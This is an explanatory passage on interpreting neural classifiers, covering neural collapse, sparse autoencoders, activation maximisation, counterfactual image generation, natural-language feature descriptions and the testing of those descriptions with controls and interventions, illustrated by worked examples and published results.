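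He and Su calculated D on the training data, where good separation can be meaningless. *Characterizing Inter-Layer Functional Mappings of Deep Learning Models* (2019) describes a network trained on photographs with random labels. Its last layers took the training images from completely mixed to almost completely separated, although the network could only memorize which image had which label. Ho saw a milder version of this when training on only 10,000 digits. Later passes through the data kept improving the separation of the training images but had almost no effect on the test images. *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation* (Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues, 2023) argues that excessive separation can itself lead to overfitting.

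Memorised labels can't explain all separation. *How deep is deep enough?* (2018) reports that digits became steadily better separated through tens of layers in networks trained without labels.

### Neural collapse

If training continues after a classifier gets every training example right, the activations in its last hidden layer can settle into a simple arrangement. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) observed this in three network designs and seven datasets, in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. The activations of each class gathered at the class mean, and the class means moved to equal distances from one another. Three means form an equilateral triangle, for example, and four form a regular tetrahedron. The final layer's weights lined up with the means, and the network assigned each input to the class with the nearest mean.

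Collapse makes it hard to find out how the network distinguishes the classes, because almost any direction separates them. If the standard deviations in our bird example shrank to a tenth of their size, unit 1 alone would classify more than 99.9999% of images correctly. High accuracy would therefore give us little reason to choose one direction over another.

Detail within a class also disappears. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, describe a network that learns to sort ten kinds of image into two groups of five. If each group collapsed to a single point, no classifier using that layer could tell its five kinds apart, and accuracy on the original ten could not exceed 20%. They tested a milder case by training networks on two broad groups and then fine-tuning them to recognise the individual classes. Networks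 taken from later in training had collapsed more and did worse. Longer training may have changed other things too, so this doesn't prove collapse was the cause.

Complete collapse is uncommon outside easy tasks. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that on MNIST the variance within classes was about a ten-thousandth of the variance between classes, but on a reduced version of ImageNet it was the larger of the two. Hill and colleagues found no strong evidence of collapse during training of normal length on four datasets, including Waterbirds. *MahaVar* (2026) notes that a trend towards collapse is often visible well before collapse is complete.

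Test images also collapse much less than training images, so they keep more of their differences. Hui and colleagues conclude that test images don't collapse at all, because their spread levels off. In AIhub's *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), researchers behind the original finding said that test data do collapse, but much more slowly.

Earlier layers are a better place to look for detail within a class. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that collapse is weaker there. Hui and colleagues found that the last hidden layer of a small network collapsed first and most.

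### Sparse autoencoders

A single direction can combine several features. Waterbirds may differ from landbirds in their feet, their bills and the water behind them, and a discriminant merges all of this into one score. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the parts. Its encoder turns a layer's activations into a long list of feature strengths,

f = ReLU(W a + b)

and its decoder rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of directions, one for each feature, plus a constant vector c:

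â = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + c

The directions d are the dictionary. It usually has many more entries than the layer has units, to allow for superposition. Training adjusts W, b, c and the dictionary on activations from a large collection of inputs, without class labels, to minimise

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises active features. Suppose the activations are (3, 1) and c is zero. With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the autoencoder needs strengths of 3 and 1, which add up to 4. If the dictionary also contains (0.95, 0.32), which points the same way as (3, 1), one feature with a strength of about 3.16 is enough. Both reconstructions are accurate, but the second has the smaller penalty. Researchers hope that directions that often reduce the penalty in this way correspond to meaningful properties of the input.

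The directions must have a fixed length, or the autoencoder could lower the penalty by making them longer and the strengths smaller. The penalty also makes the strengths slightly too low. Some versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k strongest features for each input. With either method, using fewer features per input usually makes the reconstruction less accurate, and what is lost may include something that separates the classes.

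To find separating features, the researcher runs both classes through the network and the autoencoder and compares how each feature fires. One measure is the difference in average strength. Because the decoder is linear, these differences break down the mean difference from the start of this section:

m₁ − m₂ ≈ Σᵢ (average fᵢ in class 1 − average fᵢ in class 2) dᵢ

This ranking has the same weakness as the mean difference, since a feature with a large gap between classes may also vary a lot within each class. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation helps. Features can also be ranked by the difference in how often they fire on each class. A feature that fires on 40% of waterbirds and 2% of landbirds is fairly specific to waterbirds, even if another feature that fires on nearly every bird has a larger gap in average strength.

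With thousands of features, some will differ between the two classes by chance. If we tested 16,000 irrelevant features at the 1% significance level, about 160 would pass. We should therefore rank the features on one set of examples and check the ranking on another.

Ranking features one at a time can also miss combinations that separate the classes. *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla, 2026) describes a small network that detects whether exactly one of two inputs is on. One hidden unit fires if at least one input is on, and the other fires only if both are. Each hidden unit alone can classify three of the four possible inputs correctly, but exactly one input is on whenever the first unit fires and the second doesn't, so the two units together classify all four. The paper describes each class by the set of on-off patterns it produces in the hidden units. This is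 difficult for large networks because m units have 2ᵐ possible patterns.

### Linking features to groups of classes

Some features separate whole groups of classes. Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, ranked units by the ratio

R = (lower quartile of the activations in the group) / (upper quartile of the activations outside it)

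A ratio above 1 means that at least three-quarters of the group's images activate the unit more strongly than three-quarters of the others do. For waterbirds in our example, R is 0.70 for unit 1 and 1.97 for unit 2, so this ranking also places unit 2 higher, even though its gap is smaller. The ratio would not work for most sparse autoencoder features, because they are zero so often that both quartiles would be zero.

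In the image classifier GoogLeNet, some units in a later layer singled out wheeled vehicles, but none in an early layer did. Some of the units that responded to vehicles also responded to mammals, apparently because of a shared pose. No unit singled out the group "devices". Early layers could separate broad groups, such as natural objects and artefacts, almost as well as the output layer. Alsallakh and colleagues used this finding to retrain an older classifier, AlexNet, with extra outputs that made early layers predict broad groups. The share of images whose correct label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses fell from 19.6% to 13.0%.

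A decision tree can show how features and groups are related. *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov, 2022) replaces the final layers of a classifier with trained trees. At each branching point, the tree computes w·a + b from the activations a and sends the image right if the result is at least zero, and left otherwise. The path ends at a class. Each branching point is a logistic regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which sets most of them to exactly zero.

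They applied this to 8,192 units of a VGG16 network they had fine-tuned to recognise 16 kinds of animal, vehicle and scene. The table compares their trees with an ordinary decision tree, which tests one unit at a time.

| Classifier | Nodes in the tree | Units used | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | none | 8,192 | 6.8% |
| Sparse tree | 39 | 1,366 | 7.9% |
| Sparser tree | 31 | 408 | 9.6% |
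| Ordinary tree | 1,381 | 619 | 21.2% |

When Hada and colleagues mixed the units by rotating the activation space, a sparse tree's error rose to 11.3%. This suggests that much of the class information was concentrated in small groups of individual units.

A tree can imitate a network's answers without using the same features, so the researchers tested the tree's features in the network itself. The activations are never negative, and b is close to zero in their trees. If a branching point computes 2a₁ − 3a₂, setting a₁ to zero means the result cannot be positive, so every image goes left. They used this to choose which units to switch off, and switching off about 200 of the 8,192 usually stopped the network from giving a particular answer. They could also make the network give one answer for every image, but this is weaker evidence because they added small activations to other units, and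 a fixed set of activations can produce a fixed answer whatever the image shows.

The sparser tree had one path for each class and seemed to group classes by background. Bald eagles were with killer whales and coral reefs, and airliners with school buses. Goldfish, which were in bowls rather than the sea in the training photographs, were on their own. Hada and colleagues warn that the network might misclassify an eagle standing on a road.

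### When the best separator is a shortcut

All these methods find what distinguishes the classes in the available data, whether or not it is relevant to the task. Sparse autoencoders learn their features without labels, but the ranking still depends on the two sets of examples.

Suppose that unit 1 in our example responds to the bird's shape and unit 2 to water, and that every waterbird in the original photographs is in front of water and every landbird is not. We then use the same directions and thresholds on new photographs in which half the birds of each kind are in front of water:

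| Direction | Accuracy on the original photographs | Accuracy with mixed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 alone | 69% | 69% |
| Unit 2 alone | 84% | 50% |
| Mean difference | 73% | 69% |
| Discriminant | 87% | 56% |

The discriminant loses most of its advantage over guessing because it weights the water unit eight times as heavily as the bird unit. That weighting was right for separating the original photographs, and a test on held-out photographs from the same source would have confirmed this.

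## How is a separating feature shown in a picture or put into words?

A separating direction is a list of weights, such as (0.5, 4), and we can't tell from the weights alone what the direction responds to. The simplest way to find out is to run a large collection of inputs through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit or direction most. If the top 20 images all show striped shirts, the unit may respond to stripes.

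The unit may also respond to shirts, or to the people wearing them, because real images contain many things at once. A researcher can narrow this down by also looking at images that activate the unit moderately or weakly, or by making an image that contains only what the unit responds to.

### Drawing an input that activates a unit

Activation maximisation makes such an image. Training adjusts the weights while the inputs stay fixed, and this method does the reverse. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, a 2025 paper, sets out the usual procedure. We start from a random image x, calculate how the unit's activation h(x) would change with each pixel, and take a small step in the direction that raises it:

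x ← x + η ∂h/∂x

Here η is the step size. Repeating the step is called gradient ascent. It leads to an image that no small change can improve, though a very different image might activate the unit more.

Suppose a unit computes x₁ − x₂, the difference between a pixel and its right-hand neighbour. The gradient is (1, −1). If both pixels start at a medium grey of 0.5 and the step size η is 0.1, they become (0.6, 0.4) after one step, (0.7, 0.3) after two, and reach the limits of (1, 0) after five. The result is a bright pixel beside a dark one, which is the vertical edge the unit detects.

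In a deep network, the plain procedure produces mostly noise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe images full of fine patterns that activate the network strongly but don't occur in photographs. The number of pixels might explain how this happens. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. If a unit's activation changes at a rate of only 0.001 with respect to each value, shifting every value by 0.1 in the direction that raises the activation still adds about 15. Olah and colleagues trace part of the noise to layers that skip or pool positions, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, but say that nobody fully understands the noise.

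One remedy is to penalise unnatural images. *SALVE* (2025), which draws the features of sparse autoencoders, in effect maximises

h(x) − λ₁‖x‖² − λ₂TV(x)

The λs set the strength of the penalties. The first penalty discourages extreme pixel values. The second uses the total variation (TV), which is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has 1. The TV penalty also suppresses real edges and textures.

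Making small random changes to the image before each step avoids some of this damage. Olah and colleagues moved the image by up to 16 pixels, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and rescaled it by up to 5%. Shifting a fine checkerboard by one pixel swaps its black and white squares, so it no longer activates the unit in the same way, whereas fur still looks like fur after a small shift. Olah and colleagues also adjusted broad and fine waves of brightness instead of single pixels, which seemed to give better images in fewer steps.

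A stronger remedy is to search only among images that a generator trained on real photographs can produce. These images look the most realistic, but it is hard to tell which details come from the unit and which from the generator. Some recent methods search for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model draw the right image. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that going through a prompt loses information.

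Researchers can apply activation maximisation to a direction v as well as to a unit, by searching for an image whose activation vector points as closely as possible along v. *Probing the Probes* (2025) does this for concept activation vectors. With random shifts, the images for concepts such as "boat" and "horse" contained exaggerated features related to those concepts. Earlier methods gave few interpretable images for newer, large networks such as ResNets, according to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which sets out to solve this problem.

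A clear generated image can still give the wrong idea of what a unit detects. For one unit in GoogLeNet, Olah and colleagues got an image that looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. When they generated several images at once and optimised them to differ from one another, some had no eyes and one curved upwards, but all had a texture like fur. The real images that activated the unit, including one of a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur, supported the interpretation that it responds to fur-like texture. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. A single generated image can easily miss such a mixture, so it helps to look at real examples too.

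### An early case: two kinds of white blood cell

Webb, Lei and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network*, applied these methods to a classifier that they deliberately left less accurate than it could have been. The classifier distinguished lymphocytes from neutrophils, two kinds of white blood cell that are often hard to tell apart by eye. Each fluorescence image had 78 by 78 pixels and two channels, one roughly showing the nucleus and the other the rest of the cell.

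The researchers worried that traces of the experimental set-up in the background might reveal the cell type, so they deleted every pixel below 20% of its channel's maximum. After discarding poor images, they had 10,901 lymphocytes and 17,424 neutrophils, and trained the network on 60% of them. It classified 95% of the test images correctly, compared with the 61% that always answering "neutrophil" would have achieved.

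With less strict filtering, accuracy was 97% to 98%. Webb and colleagues gave up the extra two to three points because a network that used the background might produce feature images of the background. They knew the strict filter also removed some of the cell. The extra accuracy may have come from faint parts of real cells, the set-up, or both, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

UMAP maps of about 5,600 cells, one map for each layer, showed how the classes separated. UMAP arranges high-dimensional points on a flat map and is designed to keep neighbours together. In the first layer, one group of neutrophils already stood apart, probably cells that a person could also recognise. The two classes were largely separate from the seventh of the ten convolutional layers onwards, so the network probably had more layers than it needed. These maps are less reliable than a probe's error rate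 because flattening the points distorts the distances between them.

Cells also formed clusters on the maps. To draw what was typical of a cluster, the researchers gave each channel in the layer (the grid of activations from one filter) the weight

wᵢ = ReLU((m_c,i − m_t,i) / σ_t,i)

where m_c,i is the median activation of channel i in the cluster, m_t,i is its median in the whole dataset, and σ_t,i is its standard deviation in the whole dataset. They rescaled the weights to give a vector of length 1, then used gradient ascent to find an image that activated the channels in these proportions. Here is an example with three channels:

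| Channel | Median in the cluster | Median in all cells | Standard deviation | Weight | Weight after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Channel 2 gets the largest weight because its difference is large compared with its usual variation. Channel 3 gets no weight because its difference is negative, and ReLU turns negative differences into zero. The image therefore shows only what the cluster has more of than other cells.

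Webb and colleagues also drew single channels and developed a way to remove the parts of an image that were irrelevant to the channel. They ran the finished image through the network, recorded where it activated the channel, and darkened the rest. If the darkened image still activated the channel in the same places, they had probably kept the relevant parts.

The early layers gave blocks of colour and edges, followed by textures and then shapes. Beyond the sixth layer the images became hard to interpret, and a few similar patterns dominated. Webb and colleagues suggest this is because a network's last layers should represent what distinguishes a cat from a dog, for example, and that difference need not be something a picture can show.

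They did not test this explanation, and another also fits their results. If the classes were already separate by the seventh layer, later layers may have mostly repeated a single distinction, which would explain why the images were so similar. Depth alone doesn't make feature images unreadable, since images of some late units in GoogLeNet, the 1,000-class network that Olah and colleagues studied, showed recognisable balls.

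### Changing an image until the answer flips

A difference between classes is often easier to recognise when we add it to a particular image. For example, the difference between a cat and a dog may not look like anything on its own, but we can picture a cat with a dog's floppy ears. A counterfactual image is a realistic version of an input with a small, meaningful change that makes the classifier change its answer. Adversarial examples also change the answer, but usually through changes that mean nothing to a person.

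*Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced a method called StylEx, developed at Google. An encoder compresses an image into a vector, and a generator redraws the image from this vector and the classifier's output. Inside the generator are many "style" coordinates, each of which tends to control one visible property. The researchers trained the system to minimise

loss = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

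The first two terms encourage realistic images and a smoothly behaving generator. L_rec measures how much the redrawn image differs from the original, and L_cls measures how much the classifier's output differs. The last term helps the generator preserve small details that matter to the classifier. When the researchers trained the generator on photographs of retinas without the classifier, every image it generated showed a healthy retina.

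They then looked for the coordinates that affected the classifier. They changed each coordinate in both directions on many images and chose the coordinate and direction that raised the target class's score most on average. They set aside the images on which this change had a large effect and repeated the search on the rest, so they found properties that mattered for different images.

The table shows how often changing up to ten coordinates flipped the classifier's answer in tests on 1,000 images. The comparison method selected coordinates from an ordinary generator by how much their values differed between the classes.

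| Classifier | StylEx | StylEx without the classifier in training | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

A single feature is often not enough. Cats and dogs, for example, differ in so many ways that it took 40 coordinates to flip 94% of the answers.

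The researchers also checked whether people could recognise the changes. Participants saw animations of two properties and had to match one of them to earlier examples. They were right 92% to 98% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. All of them used the word "glasses" when asked to describe the main property affecting perceived age. This shows that the classifier's answer depended on glasses, but it doesn't show that glasses are a good sign of age.

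A high flip rate is weaker evidence without such a check. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes edits that score well by painting masks and textures onto faces. These edits change the answers of several classifiers without changing anything meaningful. An edit can also change several properties at once. When a hair colour classifier relied on correlated cues, one edit changed hair colour, gender and makeup.

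### Eyeliner and exposure in medical images

In medicine, the relevant features and the shortcuts may both be unknown. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, used StylEx on eight tasks with photographs of the eye, photographs of the retina, and chest X-rays. They showed the edited images to a panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists, who tried to name each property and explain why it helped the classifier.

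Some properties were well-known signs, such as spoke-shaped opacities for cataracts and an enlarged heart for abnormal X-rays. Others were probably shortcuts. Adding thicker eyeliner raised a classifier's prediction of low haemoglobin and also the prediction that the patient was female. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected that the classifier was using makeup as a proxy for sex and age. A heatmap would have highlighted the edge of the eyelid but might not have shown that eyeliner was the reason.

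Naming a property is easier than explaining why it affects a prediction. A thicker arcus, a ring at the edge of the cornea, lowered the prediction of high blood sugar. This was surprising because both the ring and blood sugar tend to increase with age. The panel noted that the photographs came from a screening programme that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older people who remained may have been unusually healthy. This explanation is a hypothesis about the dataset, and the images can't confirm it.

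For chest X-rays, exposure affected the prediction of abnormality, perhaps because hospitals use portable machines for sicker patients. The paper's results section links abnormality to overexposed, darker images, while its abstract and discussion link it to underexposure. The experts could not interpret some properties. Lang and colleagues add that StylEx needs a lot of data, works best on standardised images, and can perform poorly on photographs that vary in background and camera angle, such as those used in dermatology.

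### Moving along the separating direction

Many newer methods generate the image with a diffusion model. One of them, MoPaDi, makes direct use of a separating direction. Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, trained an encoder to represent a small piece of a tissue slide as 512 numbers, and a diffusion model to redraw the tissue from them. They fitted a logistic regression to these numbers to distinguish types of tissue. To make a counterfactual, they moved the vector z along the regression's weights d and redrew the image:

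ẑ = z + α × 512 × d

The amplitude α sets the size of the change. When the labels applied to whole patients, the classifier was nonlinear, so the gradient of its score served as the direction of the change.

The choice of direction affects what the picture shows. Take the earlier example with waterbirds and landbirds, in which unit 1 responds to the bird's shape and unit 2 to water. The average landbird has activations of (1, 0), and logistic regression gives the score 0.5a₁ + 4a₂ − 3. This table shows where the score reaches zero, the point at which the answer flips:

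| Direction of the change | Activations when the answer flips | What changes in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's weights, (0.5, 4) | (1.08, 0.62) | Almost only the water |
| The difference of the class means, (2, 1) | (2, 0.5) | The bird and the water |

A counterfactual along the classifier's weights therefore shows what the classifier is sensitive to, which can be quite different from how the two classes usually differ. Žigutytė and colleagues present their images as explanations of the classifier, not as evidence about biology. They also separated changes in staining from changes in tissue structure, and found that structure accounted for most of the change in predictions of microsatellite instability, a marker used in bowel cancer.

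*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) leaves out the classifier to avoid its biases. The method compares two sets of images, such as scans of healthy people and of patients, separates what the sets share from what is specific to each, and swaps only the specific part. But if only the patients' scans have a hospital's label in the corner, the method could swap the label too.

*WBCAtt+* (2026) illustrates the boundary between two types of white blood cell, monocytes and lymphocytes, by editing a cell's size and the ratio of its nucleus to the rest of the cell. The resulting pictures are much easier to interpret than the late-layer images of Webb and colleagues, partly because the researchers already knew which properties mattered.

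*Deep generative classification of blood cell morphology* (Deltadahl, Gilbey and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model as the classifier. The system adds noise to an image, predicts the noise once for each possible cell type, and chooses the type with the smallest error. Ten haematologists could tell its generated cells from real ones only 52.3% of the time. Deltadahl and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned the cells' appearance instead of shortcuts. The result is evidence that the model can generate convincing cells, but it doesn't show which part of an image determines the classification. To show that, they use heatmaps based on counterfactuals.

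### From a feature to a sentence

A picture still leaves someone to work out what has changed. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, describe a method called HypotheSAEs that produces written descriptions instead. It starts from texts with a target variable, such as headlines and the number of clicks they received, and has three steps:

1. **Generate features.** An existing language model turns each text into a vector of 1,536 numbers, and a sparse autoencoder breaks these vectors into features.
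2. **Select features.** A regression predicts the target from the features, with a penalty that sets most of its coefficients to zero. The researchers adjust the penalty until the desired number of features remains, for example 20.
3. **Describe features.** A language model receives ten texts that activate a feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and proposes a property that distinguishes them. The researchers generate three descriptions and keep the one that best matches the feature on other texts.

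One feature, for example, became "mentions being surprised or shocked". Each description is a hypothesis about what predicts the target.

The description may predict the target less well than the feature does, because the two won't match perfectly. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on this loss, which they call a triangle inequality. Let Y be the target, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let Z be 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise, and let Ẑ be 1 if the description fits the text. The separation score of the feature is

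S(Z) = |E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]|

which is the difference in the average target between texts with and without the feature. S(Ẑ) is the same for the description. The mismatch between them is

δ = (1 − min{precision, recall}) / min{P(Ẑ = 0), P(Z = 0)}

Precision is the share of texts fitting the description that activate the feature, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that fit the description. The result is that

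S(Ẑ) ≥ S(Z) − δ

Suppose a feature is active in 100 of 1,000 headlines. Of these 100, 70 were successful, compared with 450 of the other 900, so the feature's separation score is S(Z) = 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The description also fits 100 headlines, 90 of which activate the feature. Precision and recall are both 0.9, and δ is 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.11, so the description's separation score must be at least about 0.09.

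That worst case occurs if the ten headlines that the description misses were all successful and the ten that it wrongly includes were all failures. Then 60 of the 100 headlines it includes were successful, compared with 460 of the other 900, a difference of 0.6 − 0.51 = 0.09.

The guarantee is often too weak to be useful. The descriptions' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged 0.84. For a description with that score, δ is at least 0.16, which is as large as most of the separation scores that Movva and colleagues found for headlines. The inequality gives us a reason to look for predictive features with accurate descriptions, but we still have to test the descriptions on new texts.

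The first test used Wikipedia articles and bills that people had already sorted into topics. Texts from five topics were marked as positive to check whether the method could recover those topics. On the Wikipedia articles, it found two exactly and came close on the other three. For instance, it described a topic about roads in the northeastern United States as roads in New York State.

They then generated 20 hypotheses for each of three real datasets. In the headline data, Upworthy had randomly shown readers one of two headlines for the same story, and the task was to predict which got more clicks. The other two tasks were to predict restaurant ratings on Yelp and the party of speakers in the US Congress. The last column of the table counts the hypotheses that were still significant on new texts when tested alongside the other 19.

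| Method | Wikipedia topics, F1 | Topics of bills, F1 | Significant hypotheses on real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.58 | 0.67 | 45 of 60 |
| BERTopic (describes groups of similar texts) | 0.48 | 0.65 | 23 of 60 |
| NLParam (describes units trained to predict the target) | 0.15 | 0.32 | 24 of 60 |
| HypoGeniC (asks a language model directly) | 0.15 | 0.25 | 20 of 60 |

Headlines that mentioned surprise or an embarrassing situation got more clicks, while those that asked the reader a question got fewer. For the speeches, earlier researchers had found that Democrats used the phrase "oil companies" more often. The new description, "criticizes oil companies", also conveys the speaker's attitude.

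The autoencoder accounted for much of the improvement. Without it, the best alternative gave 30 significant hypotheses, and its descriptions had an average F1 of 0.64 instead of 0.84. The method cost $1.29 for the speeches, compared with about $70 for NLParam.

Good prediction doesn't guarantee a useful description. On the Yelp reviews, HypoGeniC predicted ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs did. But one of its best hypotheses was that the reviewer was disappointed with the meal, which is almost the same as saying the rating was low. HypotheSAEs gave more specific reasons, such as food poisoning and rude staff.

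Labels for individual features can also fail to describe how the texts differ. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* describes a test in which a language model rewrote 500 chatbot responses in different tones, and the researchers looked for the autoencoder features that increased most. For a casual tone, the top label was about slang and informal speech. For an organised tone, the top three labels included "Qt framework and Q-prefixed technology terms", perhaps because the rewritten responses used a question-and-answer format with the letter Q. The researchers therefore recommend reading the texts as well as the labels.

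### Describing the difference between sets of images

*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces VisDiff, a similar method for images. VisDiff takes 20 random images from each of two sets, captions each image, and prompts GPT-4 to propose differences between the two groups of captions. It repeats this with other samples. It then uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to score how well every image in both sets fits each proposed difference. VisDiff ranks the differences by how well these scores separate the two sets, so a description that fits both equally well ranks low.

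Researchers tested VisDiff on pairs of image sets with known differences, counting partial matches as half right. On the hardest pairs, such as people practising yoga and people meditating in the same kind of setting, its first description scored 61% and the best of its first five scored 80%.

They also tried a method closer to the separating directions in the previous section. They subtracted the average activations of one set from those of the other and had a language model describe the result. On the hardest pairs, its first description scored only 12%. The method did much better when one set had something extra, because "clipart of an image" minus "an image" leaves "clipart". But Dunlap and colleagues say that "cat" minus "dog" has no clear meaning. This gives some independent support to Webb and colleagues' explanation of their unreadable images, although it comes from a different kind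 of network.

VisDiff can reveal differences between classifiers with similar accuracy, such as CLIP (72% on ImageNet) and a ResNet-50 (75%). VisDiff compared the images that only CLIP classified correctly with the rest, and its descriptions of the difference included "brands and specific product labeling". For tobacco shops, CLIP was 96% accurate and the ResNet was 50% accurate, and the main difference was a sign hanging from the building. CLIP's sensitivity to text helped it here, although it made CLIP less accurate on trucks with inserted logos.

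To describe ResNet's weaknesses, one study compared the images that two versions of the network got wrong with those they got right. One of the top descriptions of the difference was "people interacting with objects". A separate program then identified which images contained people. The smaller version's accuracy was 67.2% on images with people and 70.0% on those without, and the larger version's was 68.8% and 72.3%. The description was correct, but the effect was small, and clutter in scenes with people may explain it.

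The same approach works for image generators. Dunlap and colleagues compared images from two versions of Stable Diffusion and found that the newer one more often added frames or white borders, a difference nobody had reported before. A single quality score would not have shown it.

VisDiff depends on captions and CLIP, so it can miss differences that neither represents. If a captioning model described every white blood cell as "a red and green blob", GPT-4 would find no difference between the captions. The features VisDiff finds also accompany a classifier's answers but may not cause them. For this reason, *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) combines descriptions with interventions. Its agent looks at the 15 ImageNet images that a classifier scores highest, forms a hypothesis about what they have in common, and edits images to see whether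 the score changes.

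## How can a description of a feature be tested?

People usually describe a feature after looking at the inputs that activate it most. Because the description was written to fit those inputs, a fair test needs new ones. Even a description that perfectly predicts when the feature activates may be wrong about how it affects the network's output. Checking this requires changing the feature and observing the output.

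### Predicting when a feature fires

Suppose a feature fires on 100 of 10,000 sentences, and its description is "mentions a dog". Of the 150 sentences that mention a dog, 90 activate the feature. Recall is 90/100, or 90%, so the description covers most of what activates the feature. Precision is 90/150, or only 60%, so the description is too broad. Perhaps the feature responds to pet dogs but not to police dogs.

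The choice of test sentences can hide this problem. If we tested the description on 100 sentences that activate the feature and 100 that don't, it would fit 90 of the first group and, on average, fewer than one of the second, because only 60 of the 9,900 sentences that don't activate the feature mention a dog. Precision would appear to be about 99%. Testing only the top 20 sentences can't reveal low precision either, since all of them activate the feature.

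A description can also predict when a feature fires by naming something that merely accompanies the real cause. If every dog in the collection is out for a walk, "mentions a walk" will score as well as "mentions a dog". Šekrst and Geld (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that such a description may fail when the data change. They also note that the OpenAI researchers who automated this kind of test in 2023 acknowledged the problem. We can separate the two descriptions by writing sentences about sleeping dogs and about walks without dogs, then seeing which ones make the feature fire.

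### Comparing with random baselines

A probe can be accurate because of what it has learned, not because of what the network represents. Suppose a probe on a language model's activations tells nouns from verbs with 95% accuracy. As a control task, we flip a coin for each word in the vocabulary, give every occurrence of that word the resulting label, and train the same kind of probe on these labels, which have nothing to do with grammar. If the probe still gets 90% on new sentences, it can largely memorise which word has which label, and it may have done the same with nouns and verbs. If it gets only 55%, the original 95% is much stronger evidence that the network represents the distinction.

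This comparison works only if each word keeps the same label every time it occurs. If a new coin flip set the label for each occurrence, no probe could beat chance on new sentences, and the comparison would not measure memorisation.

A different control is to train a probe on an untrained network, since it can do well even when the network's weights are random, as Alain and Bengio found with handwritten digits. We can test heatmaps the same way. If a method gives the same heatmap after we randomise the network's weights, the heatmap can't explain what the network learned.

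Sparse autoencoders need random baselines too. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier 2026 study in which autoencoders with frozen, randomly initialised parts did about as well as fully trained ones at probing and at editing a model's behaviour. Good results on those two tests are therefore weak evidence that training found meaningful features, though the trained features may still be meaningful.

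### Changing the feature

A network can contain a readable property without using it, like the small network from the first section that added two numbers and then ignored the result. This also happens in networks that were not built to demonstrate it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* cites studies in which language models encoded grammatical properties their task did not require, and in which a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model depended on the property. Similarly, brain research has found that many parts of the human visual system carry information about an object's category, but only some of them predict how people categorise it.

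Šekrst and Geld give an example of a good intervention. In 2025, Anthropic researchers asked the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature described as "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". A feature for large southern cities might also have been active on the original question, but swapping it would probably not have produced California's capital. One reservation is that the features came from a substitute network trained to imitate the model, although the changed answer came from the model itself.

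Interventions need controls as well, because removing any active feature may do some damage. Hoang and colleagues studied Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, using three kinds of sparse autoencoder. They removed all the features that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples at once. As a control, they removed the same number of other features that were active about as often and as strongly, and repeated this 20 times. The table shows the results for one kind of autoencoder, on questions that the model originally answered correctly.

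| Task | Features removed | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without similar features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the word that followed a sequence earlier | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Find the label that belongs to a set of words | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Complete a rule about invented categories | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translate a word | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

The model depended on these features. With another kind of autoencoder, the difference on the copying task was small, 95.7% against 98.3%, so the result depends partly on how researchers decompose the activations.

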